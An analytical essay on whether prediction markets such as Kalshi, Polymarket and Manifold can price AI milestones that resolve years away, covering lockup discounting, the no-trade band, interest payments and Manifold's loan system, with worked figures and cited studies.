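# Can Any Market Price AI Questions That Resolve Years Away?

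## How does a wait of several years distort a market price?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts about future events, such as who will win an election or whether an AI system will pass some test before a given date. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Because the payout is fixed and the price moves with demand, newspapers and forecasters commonly read the price as a probability, so they report a contract at 30 cents as "a 30% chance". The two largest such exchanges are Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Manifold runs a similar market in play money.

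That reading works fairly well for an election next week. But many AI questions won't resolve for years, and until they do, a trader's money sits on the exchange when it could be earning a return elsewhere. A trader may therefore see that a price is wrong and still have no good reason to correct it.

### What each side pays

Every contract has a YES side, which pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO side, which pays $1 if it does not. On Polymarket, anyone can exchange $1 for one YES and one NO, or exchange a pair for $1. A YES and a NO together therefore cost $1, apart from fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. If YES cost 30 cents and NO cost 65, a trader could buy both for 95 cents and exchange them for $1, making 5 cents immediately. If the pair cost $1.05, the trader could get pairs for $1 each and sell them for the same profit.

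Most trades match two people who disagree. If one bids 30 cents for YES and another bids 70 cents for NO, the exchange matches them because their bids together fund the $1 that one of them will collect. Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that Kalshi and Polymarket both work this way. No third party guarantees the payout, so each side has to post its full stake at the start. The same is true of someone who sells a YES they don't own. Under the rules in Polymarket Exchange's *Collateral and Margin*, a person who sells at 40 cents receives the 40 cents but must post $1, which ties up 60 cents of their own money, the same amount as buying a NO.

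The platform then holds the stake until the contract resolves or the trader sells, a period called the lockup. A few large traders may be allowed to lock up less money. *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Kalshi's clearing house has asked the US derivatives regulator to let them post less than full collateral on some contracts. Ordinary traders still pay the full stake up front.

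### The no-trade band

Suppose a trader could earn a yearly return r elsewhere, in government bonds or an index fund. A dollar that arrives in T years is then worth D = 1/(1+r)^T dollars today, where D is the discount factor, because D dollars invested now would grow to $1 by then. For an AI milestone due in four years and an outside return of 4%, D is 0.855.

Now take a trader who puts the probability of the milestone at q, cares only about expected profit and means to hold the contract to the end. A YES will pay q dollars on average, and that average payout is worth qD today. The trader therefore buys YES only at a price below qD. A NO costs 1 − p, where p is the price of YES, and its average payout is worth (1−q)D today. So the trader buys NO only if 1 − p is less than (1−q)D, which is the same as

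p > 1 − (1−q)D.

The trader does nothing when the price is between these two thresholds. The gap between them is the no-trade band, and its width is 1 − D whatever the trader believes.

If a trader believes YES has a 30% chance, the band runs from 25.6 to 40.2 cents. Suppose the market price is 38 cents. The trader thinks YES is overpriced by eight cents and expects NO, which costs 62 cents, to pay 70 cents on average. But 62 cents invested in bonds at 4% grows to 72.5 cents over the same four years, so the trader buys the bonds and the price stays at 38 cents.

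| Belief | Outside return | Lowest price the trader tolerates | Highest price the trader tolerates | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 25.6¢ | 40.2¢ | 32.9¢ |
| 5% | 4% | 4.3¢ | 18.8¢ | 11.5¢ |
| 95% | 4% | 81.2¢ | 95.7¢ | 88.5¢ |
| 30% | 10% | 20.5¢ | 52.2¢ | 36.3¢ |

The width of the band depends heavily on r. Ten per cent is roughly the long-run average return on large US stocks, so it is a natural choice of r for a trader who would otherwise hold an index fund, though stocks carry risks that bonds do not. At that rate the band covers almost a third of the price scale, so a trader who is quite sure that the milestone has a 30% chance would not bet against a price of 50 cents.

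On a question like "will this happen by 2030?", YES can pay as soon as the milestone arrives, while NO can't pay until the deadline. If a trader believes the milestone has a 30% chance of arriving, and would arrive two years in if it does, the price below which they would buy YES rises from 25.6 to 27.7 cents. The YES price above which they would buy NO stays at 40.2 cents. The range in which they would buy neither therefore narrows from below, and most of the prices left in it are too high.

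### Why the pull is towards 50%

A long wait cannot make both the YES and NO contracts too cheap, because their prices must add up to $1. If YES is too cheap, NO is too expensive. Long-dated contracts therefore differ from a bond, which trades below its face value until it matures.

The midpoint of the band, the average of the two thresholds, is 0.5 + (q − 0.5)D. When D is 1, the midpoint equals the belief q. Delay lowers D, which moves the midpoint towards 50 cents from either side, so the 5% belief in the table has a midpoint of 11.5 cents and the 95% belief has one of 88.5 cents.

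The band is also lopsided. For the 5% belief, it extends less than a cent below the belief and almost 14 cents above it. Traders with that belief would buy YES at 4 cents, but they would not bet against it at 15 cents, three times the price they think is right. They stay out because correcting an overpriced long shot means buying NO, which locks up a lot of money for each contract.

The common shortcut "price equals probability times D" fails for the same reason. At a 30% belief in YES, it prices YES at 25.6 cents and NO at 59.8 cents. Anyone could then buy the pair for 85.5 cents and immediately exchange it for $1. Using the shortcut in reverse, to get a probability from a price, gives contradictory answers. Dividing a 30-cent YES price by D gives a 35% probability of YES, but dividing the 70-cent NO price by D gives 82% for NO, and therefore 18% for YES.

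There is a case where the shortcut does fairly well. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use the equation to study contracts whose outcome is hardly in doubt. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where NO traded at around 96 cents for months. A buyer at that price stood to earn about 4.2% by the time the contract paid, which looks much more like a return on locked money than a 4% chance of the Second Coming. (Their discount covers more than forgone interest, since it also includes the trouble of getting out and the risk that the platform fails or rules wrongly.)

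This requires somebody willing to hold YES at 4 cents without asking for a return, and such people seem to exist. Burgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found that modest disagreement and a small tendency to overstate small probabilities were enough to reproduce the pattern of prices on Kalshi. *Makers and Takers*, a summary of the same research, reports very poor average returns on cheap contracts. When long-shot bettors take one side and patient investors the other, the investors' side trades at about probability times D. The same can't be assumed for an AI milestone at 30%, because nobody can tell in advance which side the patient investors will be on.

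### Two models of where the price settles

The band shows only the prices at which a given trader would not trade. Finding the actual price requires a market of traders with different beliefs, and two papers from the early 2010s present such markets.

In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) assume that all traders have the same budget and are not averse to risk. Each trader puts the whole budget on one side or stays out. They draw the band the other way round, fixing the price and finding which beliefs lead a trader to stay out. At a price of 30 cents on the four-year contract, everyone who puts the probability between 18% and 35% stays out. Those limits are the two answers that the shortcut gave above. The width of this range is 1/D − 1, here 17 percentage points, so two people who both plan to hold to the end must disagree by more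 than 17 points before any price suits them both. At an outside return of 10%, they must disagree by more than 46 points.

When traders abstain, one side of the market usually loses more of them than the other. Suppose the price is 80 cents and 1/D is 1.1. Traders with beliefs between 78% and 88% drop out. The YES side loses everyone from 80% to 88%, while the NO side loses only those from 78% to 80%. With more buyers than sellers gone, the price usually has to fall, though this depends on how beliefs are spread. Page and Clemen prove that small amounts of discounting move the price towards 50% when more traders have beliefs just on the extreme side of the price than just on the moderate side. Any symmetric, single-peaked spread of beliefs meets that condition. They also simulated markets of 10,000 traders with heavier discounting, with and without risk aversion. Prices moved towards 50%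 in every simulation, most strongly when they were near 0% or 100%.

Favourite-longshot bias is the tendency for unlikely outcomes to cost too much and likely ones too little. In this model, delay increases the bias, but some of it exists even without a wait. When the price is low, each trader's budget buys many YES contracts, so a minority of optimists can balance a majority of pessimists, and the price ends up closer to 50% than the median trader's belief.

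Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, starts from the unequal stakes of YES and NO buyers. At a price of 20 cents, a trader who believes the probability is 22% expects to make 2 cents on a stake of 20, a return of 10%. A trader who believes it is 18% expects the same 2 cents on a stake of 80, a return of 2.5%. Neither return justifies a four-year wait if money earns 4% a year elsewhere, since that compounds to about 17%. To beat that, a YES buyer needs a belief above 23.4%, only 3.4 points from the price, while a NO buyer needs one below 6.4%, 13.6 points away. Optimists therefore enter more readily than pessimists, which pushes the price up.

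Maresca treats these as two different explanations, one about outside investments and one about discounting. The algebra suggests they are closer than that. In Maresca's restatement of Antweiler's model, the number of YES contracts a trader wants is proportional to

ln[q/(1−q)] − ln[p/(D−p)].

Setting this to zero gives p = qD, and doing the same for NO gives p = 1 − (1−q)D, the same two thresholds as before.

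The models differ in how much people bet. Antweiler's traders dislike risk, so they buy a little when just past the threshold and more when far past it, while Page and Clemen's traders stake everything as soon as they cross it. With no wait, Antweiler's price is therefore an average of the traders' beliefs (measured in log-odds, the logarithm of q/(1−q) for a believed probability q), and the pull towards 50% comes entirely from the lockup. If Page and Clemen are right, a long-dated contract that looks biased would have been somewhat biased even without the wait, so delay explains only part of the bias. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to traders who could choose between a safe 4% return and a risky 10% return, and calculated that an event with a true chance of 5%, two years away, would trade at about 11.5 cents.

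In both models, no trader who discounts at D will pay more than D for a YES, even if certain of winning, so the four-year contract should never trade above 85.5 cents. The same argument applied to NO means it should never trade below 14.5 cents. Page and Clemen admit that their own data contradict this. On Intrade, an early prediction exchange, long-dated contracts did trade near 0 and 1, and at those prices they seemed fairly accurate. They suggest that the people trading there may be gamblers, or may want to move a price that the public watches. The limits are therefore best taken to describe only the patient, calculating traders in the market. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which would also relax the limits by bringing D closer to 1.

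### Can't traders just sell early?

The derivation above assumes that traders hold to resolution, but Polymarket lets them sell at any time. Page and Clemen concede that their model, with one moment for buying and one for the payout, is a simplistic picture of a market where people change positions continuously.

The trader who believes 30% and sees a price of 38 buys NO at 62 cents. If the market price falls to 30 within a year, they can sell at 70 cents for a 13% gain, which beats both the index fund and the bonds. The trade beats an outside return of 4% a year even if the correction takes up to three years, but to beat 10% the correction has to come within about fifteen months.

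Selling early gains nothing unless another trader has a change of mind, because the next buyer of the NO makes the same calculation over a shorter wait. With one year left, another trader with the same 30% belief and a 4% outside return would pay at most 67.3 cents. Selling at that price after three years returns about 2.8% a year, still less than the bonds. In general, the most that a like-minded buyer will pay rises at exactly the rate r as the deadline approaches, so selling the contract is no better than keeping it.

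News doesn't automatically give a trader the chance to sell early at a profit. A trader who puts the probability at 30% today should expect, on average, to put it at 30% after the next big model release. The trader profits when news moves other people's estimates towards their own. AI milestones offer more chances of this than most long-dated questions, because new models and test results arrive every few months, so the hold-to-the-end band probably overstates how much mispricing traders will tolerate on these questions. The Second Coming contract in Gebele and Matthes is at the other extreme. Holders of NO could have sold at any time, but almost everyone already agreed about the outcome, so they had no shift in opinion to wait for, and the price stayed near 96 cents for months.

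The chance to sell before a question resolves can also push the price away from what traders believe. A trader who thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening might buy YES at 38 cents, hoping to sell it at 45 when the next AI release causes excitement.

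## How large is the distortion on real-money markets, and does interest remove it?

To check a market's prices, researchers gather many contracts that traded at the same price, say 20 cents, and count how many paid out. If the prices were accurate probabilities, about 20% should have paid out. Working out how much of any gap between price and payout rate comes from the wait for resolution is harder, because prices can be wrong for other reasons.

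### How far prices stray

Page and Clemen tested their model on 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 and ran for about a month or longer, with more than 500,000 trades in total. The outcomes of related markets are linked (if one candidate wins a primary, the others lose), so the researchers sorted the markets into 597 groups and drew ten trades from each. This also kept a presidential race with tens of thousands of trades from dominating the sample.

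Contracts that traded at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. Prices in political markets were further off, with payout rates of 10.9% and 92.8%. These figures pool trades from every distance to the deadline, so they don't show how much of the bias comes from the wait. But when Page and Clemen separated the trades made more than 100 days before expiry from the later ones, the earlier trades were more biased in both political and non-political markets.

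Page and Clemen also found that buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it would have earned 9.55% on average in the second half of their data. The profit disappears for a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year. They call such rates somewhat high, but say that people who want to keep betting may value having their money free that much. For anyone whose alternative is a bond or an index fund, the wait doesn't seem enough to explain the bias.

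*Makers and Takers* follows 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the closing day and up to ten days before it. Waiting ten days costs a trader who could earn 10% a year elsewhere only about a quarter of a cent on each dollar. Yet the favourite-longshot bias appears on every one of those days and is about as strong on the closing day as ten days earlier, so lockup cannot have caused it. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money.

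In cents, though, the Kalshi bias is small. The researchers' fitted line implies that a 20-cent YES is about one cent too expensive and an 80-cent YES about one cent too cheap. The gaps on Intrade were 4.7 and 7.4 cents. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the wait accounts for most of the Intrade gap. But the two exchanges served different traders, about fifteen to twenty years apart, so I would not put much weight on the exact share.

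### The price of waiting on Polymarket

Gebele and Matthes measured the effect of the wait more directly. They selected Polymarket contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days and did not collapse later. They excluded events where traders can free part of their stake by converting NO contracts. For each length of wait, they took the highest-priced contracts, reasoning that these carried the least doubt, and calculated the annual return from holding them until they paid.

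That return averaged 3.06%, 4.36% or 6.89%, depending on how strictly "highest" was defined. The Second Coming contract, at 4.2%, is typical.

They then tested whether this return explains why prices are less accurate when resolution is further away. In a sample of 4,273 markets, each extra year until resolution put the price of a near-certain contract about 6 cents further below its eventual payout. Correcting prices for the three estimated returns removed 48%, 60% and 88% of that effect. The correction worked about as well when they estimated the return on one set of events and applied it to another.

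The 88% is the least reliable of these figures. A looser definition of "highest" includes contracts whose outcomes are somewhat uncertain, and doubt about a distant event lowers a price just as a discount for waiting does. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that this raises their estimated returns. Dropping the contracts that later collapsed may also exaggerate the original 6 cents, because it removes favourites that lost and makes the remaining contracts look too cheap. Contracts with longer to run also have more time to collapse.

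Their correction also improved overall accuracy much less. Among contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it removed about 20% of the squared gap between prices and actual payout rates. So the wait seems to explain a good part of why the bias grows with time, but a smaller part of the bias itself.

If returns of 3% to 7% a year held for four years, an outcome that everyone considered certain would trade at 77 to 89 cents, and the opposite outcome at 11 to 23 cents. That is a large distortion for an AI milestone that almost nobody expects. These prices are extrapolated, since most of the data come from much shorter waits. The study has no direct measurement for a milestone priced near 40 cents.

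### What the platforms pay

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions on 10 October 2024. Its announcement, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, gave a rate of 4.05% on cash and positions, which would move with the Federal Reserve's rates. The announcement describes the payment as interest on the collateral behind each position, which suggests that the money comes from what customers' deposits earn. Because a YES and a NO are together worth $1, paying interest on the market value of both costs the same as paying it on the dollar locked as collateral.

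By early December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.50% interest on every position, including those in AI contracts. It values each position daily at the last traded price. Customers who are outside the United States or whose average balance is below $250 don't earn this interest, so they still bear the full cost of tying up their money until a contract resolves.

Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a more selective scheme. It pays 4% a year on positions in chosen events, out of its own treasury, and reserves the right to cap the total. As of March 2026 the list had 13 events, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine. None was about AI, so traders holding Polymarket contracts on AI milestones earned no interest.

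The selective reward could even worsen the distortion in contracts that don't earn it. A trader can buy both YES and NO in a rewarded event and collect 4% with almost no exposure to the outcome. Gebele and Matthes point out that this gives traders a reason to demand a higher return on unrewarded contracts, but the two have not yet seen clear signs of this effect.

The stockbroker Interactive Brokers offers contracts from several exchanges but pays interest only on those from ForecastEx. In July 2026, the rate was 3.13% on the position's closing market value.

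### How far interest closes the no-trade band

Suppose a platform pays a yearly rate i on the market value of a position, and the price stays at p until the contract resolves. Someone who buys YES then collects ip each year on top of the possible $1. Discounted at the outside return r, those payments are worth p(i/r)(1 − D) today. The trader breaks even when the price equals the discounted payout plus the discounted interest, which gives

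p = qD / [1 − (i/r)(1 − D)].

The same reasoning applies to NO, with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q. Interest therefore has the same effect as replacing D with a larger discount factor,

D* = D / [1 − (i/r)(1 − D)].

When i equals r, D* is 1, so both thresholds equal the trader's belief and the band disappears. For example, a trader who could otherwise earn 4% on a bond has no reason to stay out of a market that also pays 4%.

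The same interest narrows the band much less for a trader who could earn 10% in an index fund instead. If that trader believes the probability is 30% and has four years to wait, 4% interest narrows the band from 20.5–52.2 cents to 23.5–45.2 cents. The trader would still ignore a price of 45 cents, which is 50% above the 30 cents they think is right.

Kalshi lists a contract that pays if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work). An undated snapshot from the crypto wallet Solflare, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, shows the contract at 44%. The table shows which beliefs would lead a trader to stay out at that price, assuming a three-year wait.

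| Outside return | Stays out with no interest | Stays out with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 37% to 49% | 43% to 45% |
| 10% | 25% to 59% | 32% to 53% |

If bond investors set the price, Kalshi's interest makes 44 cents a fairly precise measure of their beliefs. If the people with the best information about AI would otherwise hold stocks, the price could be ten points off without attracting any of them to trade. Kalshi itself now offers some customers a better return than 3.5% through a capped promotion that pays 7% on positions in perpetual futures, which are bets with no expiry date on asset prices.

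These calculations assume a constant price, but in practice prices move. Maresca gives the example of a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25. The trader put in $500 but now earns interest on only $250, whereas a bond would have kept paying interest on the full $500. Because interest is paid on market value, it rises and falls with the value of a trader's position, which adds to the risk of betting.

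On a "by 2030" contract, each month that passes without the milestone tends to lower the price of YES, so interest payments usually shrink for YES holders and grow for NO holders.

### Does it work in practice?

Intrade paid interest too, at an ordinary bank rate on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found the bias. They suggest that the threshold may have been too high, or the rate too low. Skilled traders may be especially hard to attract to long bets, which tie up money they could use for several short ones. Someone who expects to make 2% on each trade could make over 10% from five short bets in a row.

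Newer evidence is more encouraging but limited. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket for most waiting periods, as expected if interest helps. They call the comparison only suggestive because the platforms also differ in users, fees and rules.

*How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a blog post by the founder of the trading-software company Quantcha, reports that a bet on the Seattle Seahawks to win the next Super Bowl costs 8.5 cents on Kalshi, which pays interest on it, and 10.5 cents on Polymarket, which does not. If 8.5% is the right probability, buying NO on Polymarket returns about 2.2% over the nine months to settlement. A 4% bond returns about 3% over the same period, so the gap can persist. The example fits the theory, but it is only one contract, and the Polymarket market was so thin that $30,000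 would have bought every NO on offer, so its price could be wrong for many other reasons.

A proper test would compare many long-dated contracts with and without interest, from opening to resolution. Kalshi has paid interest for only a little over two years, so hardly any long-dated contracts have earned it from opening to resolution. Maresca therefore simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2, five instructed to tolerate a lot of risk and five a moderate amount.

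Every trader started with $10,000 and privately saw how often an event with the same true probability, either 5% or 95%, had occurred in 200 random draws. They traded for ten rounds and then split their remaining cash between a safe asset earning 4% a year and a risky one with an expected return of 10%. The wait for resolution was either four days or two years, and positions earned either the safe rate or nothing. Maresca ran 100 markets for each of the four combinations.

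| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best bid and best offer | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |
| Trading volume per market | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed 0.60 points, or about 83%, of that. The 83% is a loose estimate because the 0.60 has a margin of roughly half a point either way. Averaged over all ten rounds, the effect of interest on prices was too small to distinguish from chance. Its effect on participation was much clearer. Traders mostly left the two-year market when it paid no interest, and paying interest brought most of their money back.

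The price lost surprisingly little accuracy when they left, given that Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted an error of about 6 points. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, and suggests that distant events in real markets are simply harder to forecast. That could explain some of the difference from Intrade, but not the difference from the model, which assumes the same information as the simulation.

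The comparison with Intrade is also less reliable than it looks. Maresca says Page and Clemen found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points for trades more than 100 days from expiry, but the overall gaps they report are 4.7 and 7.4 points, across trades at every distance from expiry. Both sets of figures measure the whole bias, while Maresca's 0.72 points measure only what a longer wait adds.

I suspect the small error has more to do with the simulated traders. Each saw 200 draws, which typically put their estimates within about 1.5 points of the truth, so they had little to disagree about. The no-trade band can leave a wrong price uncorrected, but someone has to move the price away from the truth first. Enthusiasts and long-shot gamblers do that in real markets, and some traders in markets on AI timelines disagree by tens of points. Maresca notes that markets of language models produce weaker bubbles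 than markets of people.

The simulation may also overstate how well interest works. Maresca calculated interest on the final trading price, so traders never saw it shrink during the two years. The simulation left out cautious traders because they had rarely bet in pilot runs. Each simulation also had only one market, so traders could not choose a series of short bets over a long one, an option that Page and Clemen thought might keep the best traders away from long markets.

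Maresca argues that the interest rate a platform should pay need not exceed the return on a safe asset, since traders who could have taken the risky 10% still came back for 4%. Page and Clemen thought the rate might have to be considerably higher than a bank's. For AI contracts, I would give more weight to the simulation's result on participation than to its estimate of the error, because traders have to be in the market before they can correct a price.

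## Do Manifold's loans solve the problem for play money?

Manifold's users bet mana, which they can't exchange for cash or deposit in a bank or fund. Mana still has a time value because other markets on the site resolve sooner. A trader who locks up mana for four years on a 2030 question can't use it to bet on next week's election, collect the winnings and bet again.

That value varies widely between users. One heavy trader, commenting on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), reported earning about 4,000 mana a month on a net worth of about 120,000 mana, plus slightly more than that in loans. This is a return of about 20% a year on everything invested, twice the long-run return on large US stocks. But a trader who posts as brod notes in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* that much of the mana supply sits unused in large accounts. The owners of those accounts give up almost nothing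 by making a long-term bet.

### How the loans came about

The problem came up almost as soon as Manifold opened. In early 2022 the site had a market on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. One trader bet the price down from 58% to 40% and thought the bet was good value, but expected the stake to stay locked up unless other people's estimates fell. Manifold's team had four tentative remedies: small interest-free loans on a user's first 10 mana, larger loans against long bets, side markets on what the Olympiad market's price would be a few weeks later, and a fee on idle balances. The fee would have penalized users for leaving mana unused, but it would not have reduced the incentive to choose short bets over long ones.

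The team chose loans, and by May the site had experimented with lending mana for bets, according to the blog post *Manifold Markets* (2022). In August, Manifold introduced a new version that lent back part of each bet every Monday (Manifold, 2022). Payments later became daily, and for a time Manifold lent back 2% of the remaining stake each day, so someone who bet 1,000 mana got 20 back the next day and 19.6 the day after. Manifold said the loans were meant to make it worthwhile to bet on markets that were months or years from resolving.

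Manifold stopped lending in 2024, when it was preparing to offer cash prizes. In *Why pivot*, a company note to users, SG explained that cash prizes meant treating mana as a liability. An unpaid loan could then have cost the company real money. Manifold had dropped the prize scheme by March 2025, and traders were collecting daily loans again by about the middle of that year.

By early January 2026, Manifold had cut its loan speed, the share of a position it lends back each day, to 1%. Commenters on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) remembered 1.5% shortly before and 4% long before that. Manifold soon replaced the daily loan with margin loans, which traders request and pay interest on, and began paying 5% a year on open positions. Soon after, it brought back the free daily loan alongside the margin loans and stopped paying the 5% interest.

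### What a loan does to a four-year bet

At a loan speed of 1%, Manifold lends the trader 1% of the stake that is still locked each day. After 100 days the trader has 63% of the stake back, and after a year 97%. When the market resolves, Manifold deducts the loan, win or lose. Someone who staked 1,000 mana, got 970 back and then lost the bet must repay the 970, so the loan makes mana available sooner but doesn't reduce how much the trader can lose.

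Brod argues that such loans can never make a fair bet worth taking for anyone who prefers mana sooner to later. In the essay's example, a trader bets 100 mana on a coin flip that pays out in a week, and each day's delay makes a payment worth 1% less to them. Without loans, the bet is worth −6.8 mana today. Loans improve this to −6.6 by giving the trader about 6.8 mana in instalments during the week, to be repaid at the end. Faster loans would shrink the loss further, but Manifold could remove it only by lending back the whole stake at once, because any part returned later would have been locked up in the meantime.

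This is correct, but loans help least with a one-week bet, since less than 7% of the stake comes back before the market resolves. The discount of 1% a day is also extreme, because it makes mana due in a year worth less than 3% of its face value.

At a discount of 4% a year, the same fair bet loses 14.5 mana over four years without loans and only about 1 mana with them. If mana can earn 20% a year elsewhere, loans cut the loss from 52 mana to 5. With loans, the average unit of mana comes back after about 100 days whether the market runs for four years or forty, so a longer wait adds almost nothing to the loss. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a reply to brod, gives the general rule that the effective lockup is one divided by the loan speed.

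A platform doesn't need people to take fair bets. The accuracy of its prices depends on the width of the no-trade band. Let L be today's value of the loans a trader will receive for each mana staked. On a long market nearly the whole stake comes back before resolution, so the trader pays 1 now, receives loans worth L and repays an amount worth D. The net cost is 1 − L + D, and the loans have the same effect as replacing the discount factor D with

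D* = D / (1 − L + D).

For four years at 4%, D is 0.855 and L is 0.989, which gives a D* of about 0.988. The table shows the band on a four-year market for a trader who believes the chance is 30%, assuming a constant price. The loans have a speed of 1% and no cap, and the interest is the 5% a year that Manifold briefly paid.

| What mana earns elsewhere | No loans or interest | 5% interest | Uncapped loans |
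|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 25.6% to 40.2% | Never stays out | 29.6% to 30.9% |
| 20% a year | 14.5% to 66.2% | 16.6% to 61.2% | 27.3% to 36.3% |

As with real money, interest helps most when a trader's outside return is low. Interest of 5% more than compensates a trader who could earn 4% on the mana elsewhere, but it barely helps one who could earn 20%, and successful traders are the most important to attract. Loans work tolerably well for both kinds of trader.

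### Where the borrowing runs out

Those figures assume that Manifold keeps lending. As of April 2026, Manifold gives every user a free daily loan worth 1% to 3% of their positions, depending on membership tier. Paying members can also take margin loans at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year. Loans are available only on public, ranked markets that are at least a day old and have more than ten traders.

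Borrowing limits depend on a trader's equity, the value of all their positions minus what they owe. Traders can owe up to 100% of their equity on the free and cheapest paid tiers, 200% on the next tier and 300% on the highest. Nobody can borrow more than 5% of their equity against a single market, or more than 10% in a day. Free loans on a position also stop once they equal what the trader paid for it.

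Manifold now seems to calculate the daily loan as a percentage of a position's whole value, not just the part still locked. If so, a free user whose position holds its value gets the entire stake back in 100 days, and the loss on a fair four-year bet, at 4% a year, drops to about half a mana per 100 staked.

The cap on loans for each market matters more. Suppose a trader with 10,000 mana in equity bets 1,000 on an AI milestone four years away. Manifold lends at most 500 against that bet. At a 4% annual discount rate, waiting costs the trader about 74 mana, compared with 145 without loans and 11 or less with uncapped loans.

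Traders who bet against unlikely events reach this cap first, because NO shares cost more than YES shares. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), by a developer at the rival play-money site PlayMoney, gives the example of a market at 2%, where a sceptic has to put up 4,900 mana on NO to match an enthusiast who spends 100 on YES. To borrow all of that back, the sceptic would need equity of 98,000 mana. If enthusiasts push the price up, the sceptic's position loses value, which reduces the equity that sets the borrowing limit.

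The cap on total borrowing affects anyone who makes many long bets. Twenty markets at 5% each use up a free user's allowance. After that, a new long bet brings no loan, and every loan already tied to a 2030 market takes up borrowing capacity that short bets could use repeatedly. Irigi, a trader commenting on the January changes, argued that a total cap without interest therefore pushes people towards short markets. Irigi wrote that with only a per-market cap, a trader who stayed under it did not have to think about how long a market would last.

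The trader who had been earning 4,000 mana a month was already in this position, with loans of about 126,000 mana against a net worth of 121,000. They could see returns of more than 5% on a three-year market but had no mana left to invest. A margin loan would not have helped, since three years of interest at 0.03% a day comes to about 33%.

Other users doubted that many people would hit the total cap without trying. One user replied that they had hit it gradually, just from being on the site a long time. So the loans should work well for a newcomer who makes a few modest long bets, and much less well for veterans who already hold dozens of them. A market on a distant AI milestone probably relies heavily on the veterans to correct its price.

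### Why not pay interest instead?

Brod wanted interest to replace loans altogether. In the seven-day example, paying 1% a day on the stake improves the value of the bet from −6.8 mana to −0.07, and a slightly higher rate would bring it to zero. Because traders differ in what they could earn elsewhere, Brod proposed different rates for different accounts, perhaps 30% a year for people with less than 10,000 mana and 3% for those with more than a million. Manifold could try this more easily than Kalshi, since it can create mana at will.

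Creating mana still has a cost, because it makes everyone else's worth less. Ziddletwix, another trader, objected that interest would be enormously expensive in these terms, while loans cost the site only what insolvent users fail to repay. Ziddletwix also thought brod was solving the wrong problem, and that people avoid distant questions mainly because the reward is so far off, though they may also doubt that Manifold will still exist in 2029. Interest makes a long bet as attractive as a short one, but a user who has run out of mana can't make any bet without a loan. The daily loan button also gives users a reason to come back to the site.

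This has some merit, although Manifold's older rules presented loans as a remedy for long lockups, and the fear that the site might close is itself a reason to discount a distant payout. The reply to brod took a middle position, arguing that interest offsets most of the effect of delay but recommending loans as well, because good traders could earn more than a safe return on mana that is locked up. The table suggests that for those traders, loans offset most of the effect, as long as they have room to borrow.

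Abuse was the more immediate problem. Anyone can create a market on Manifold, even one whose answer is certain. Before the 5% scheme began, a commenter called Sketchy announced a plan to open a long-term market named "resolves YES", put almost their entire balance into it and use it as a piggy bank. When Manifold withdrew the interest, it said that users had created more fake markets to collect it than expected. Kalshi is less exposed to such abuse because it decides which contracts to list.

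Manifold also said that the return of daily loans had made interest less necessary, and it thought it could spend the same amount of new mana on something users would find more exciting. It had trouble finding a safe way to pay interest, because users could exploit daily payments in mana, and payments in extra shares would have made the site more confusing. Ending interest also made margin loans more expensive. Traders could previously use the 5% interest to offset part of the 11% charged on the loan, but now they pay the full 11%.

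PlayMoney's developer proposed long-term forecasts without stakes. People would earn reputation points for these forecasts, and the site would give more weight to people with a good record on questions that resolve sooner. No currency would be locked up, so the site would have nothing to lend back or pay interest on. But the forecast would depend on the site's formula for weighting people, whereas in a market, each trader's weight depends on how much they are willing to risk.

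### What the loans cost, and what they achieved

Lending against open bets lets people take positions whose losses they couldn't cover from their own balance. Manifold deducts the loan even when a bet loses, so a run of bad bets can push an account below zero. One trader reported still receiving daily loans on positions worth less than the debt against them. The loan caps limit this risk, and loosening them to help long bets would restore some of it.

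*Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes the most dramatic failure. A user noticed that Manifold's prices rarely get close to 100%, even when the outcome is certain, and tried to profit from this bias. The user borrowed heavily from other traders and from the platform, then lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. An attempt to clear the debt by getting the Canadian election market resolved wrongly failed because Manifold soon reversed the transfers. The account ended about 5 million mana in debt.

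It is still unknown whether loans made long-dated prices more accurate. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critical essay by a regular user, calls the idea plausible but says nobody has demonstrated it, and no later study seems to have done so. The 2025 newsletter reports that Manifold is well calibrated overall but less accurate than real-money sites on shared questions, a comparison that can't isolate the effect of loans.

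Researchers could test whether loans help by comparing the accuracy of markets equally far from resolution before, during and after the 2024 suspension of lending. But Manifold changed its fees, its rewards for creating markets and the price of mana at about the same time, so any of these changes could also explain a difference in accuracy.

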